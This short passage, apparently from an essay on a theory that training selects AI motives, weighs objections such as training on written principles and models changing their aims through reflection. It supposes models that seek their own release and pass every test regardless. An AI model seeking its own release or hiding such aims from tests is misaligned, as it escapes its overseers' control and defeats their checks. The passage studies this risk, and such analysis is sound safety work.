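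Another objection is that developers now shape motives partly through text, by training models on written principles or on descriptions of the models' character. The theory can treat this training as one more cause of selection, but it then predicts less. In a later clarification, its proponents also concede that the theory leaves out reflection. A system that thinks at length about what it wants may change its aims in ways that selection on behavior doesn't explain, and such reflection could be the main influence on those aims.

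Developers choose among only a few full-scale models, so, as in a small hyperparameter search, they are unlikely to select a model with a motive that rarely arises. But if most training runs produced a model that sought its own release, developers would probably release one even if they chose at random, and a test that all such models passed would not lower the risk.
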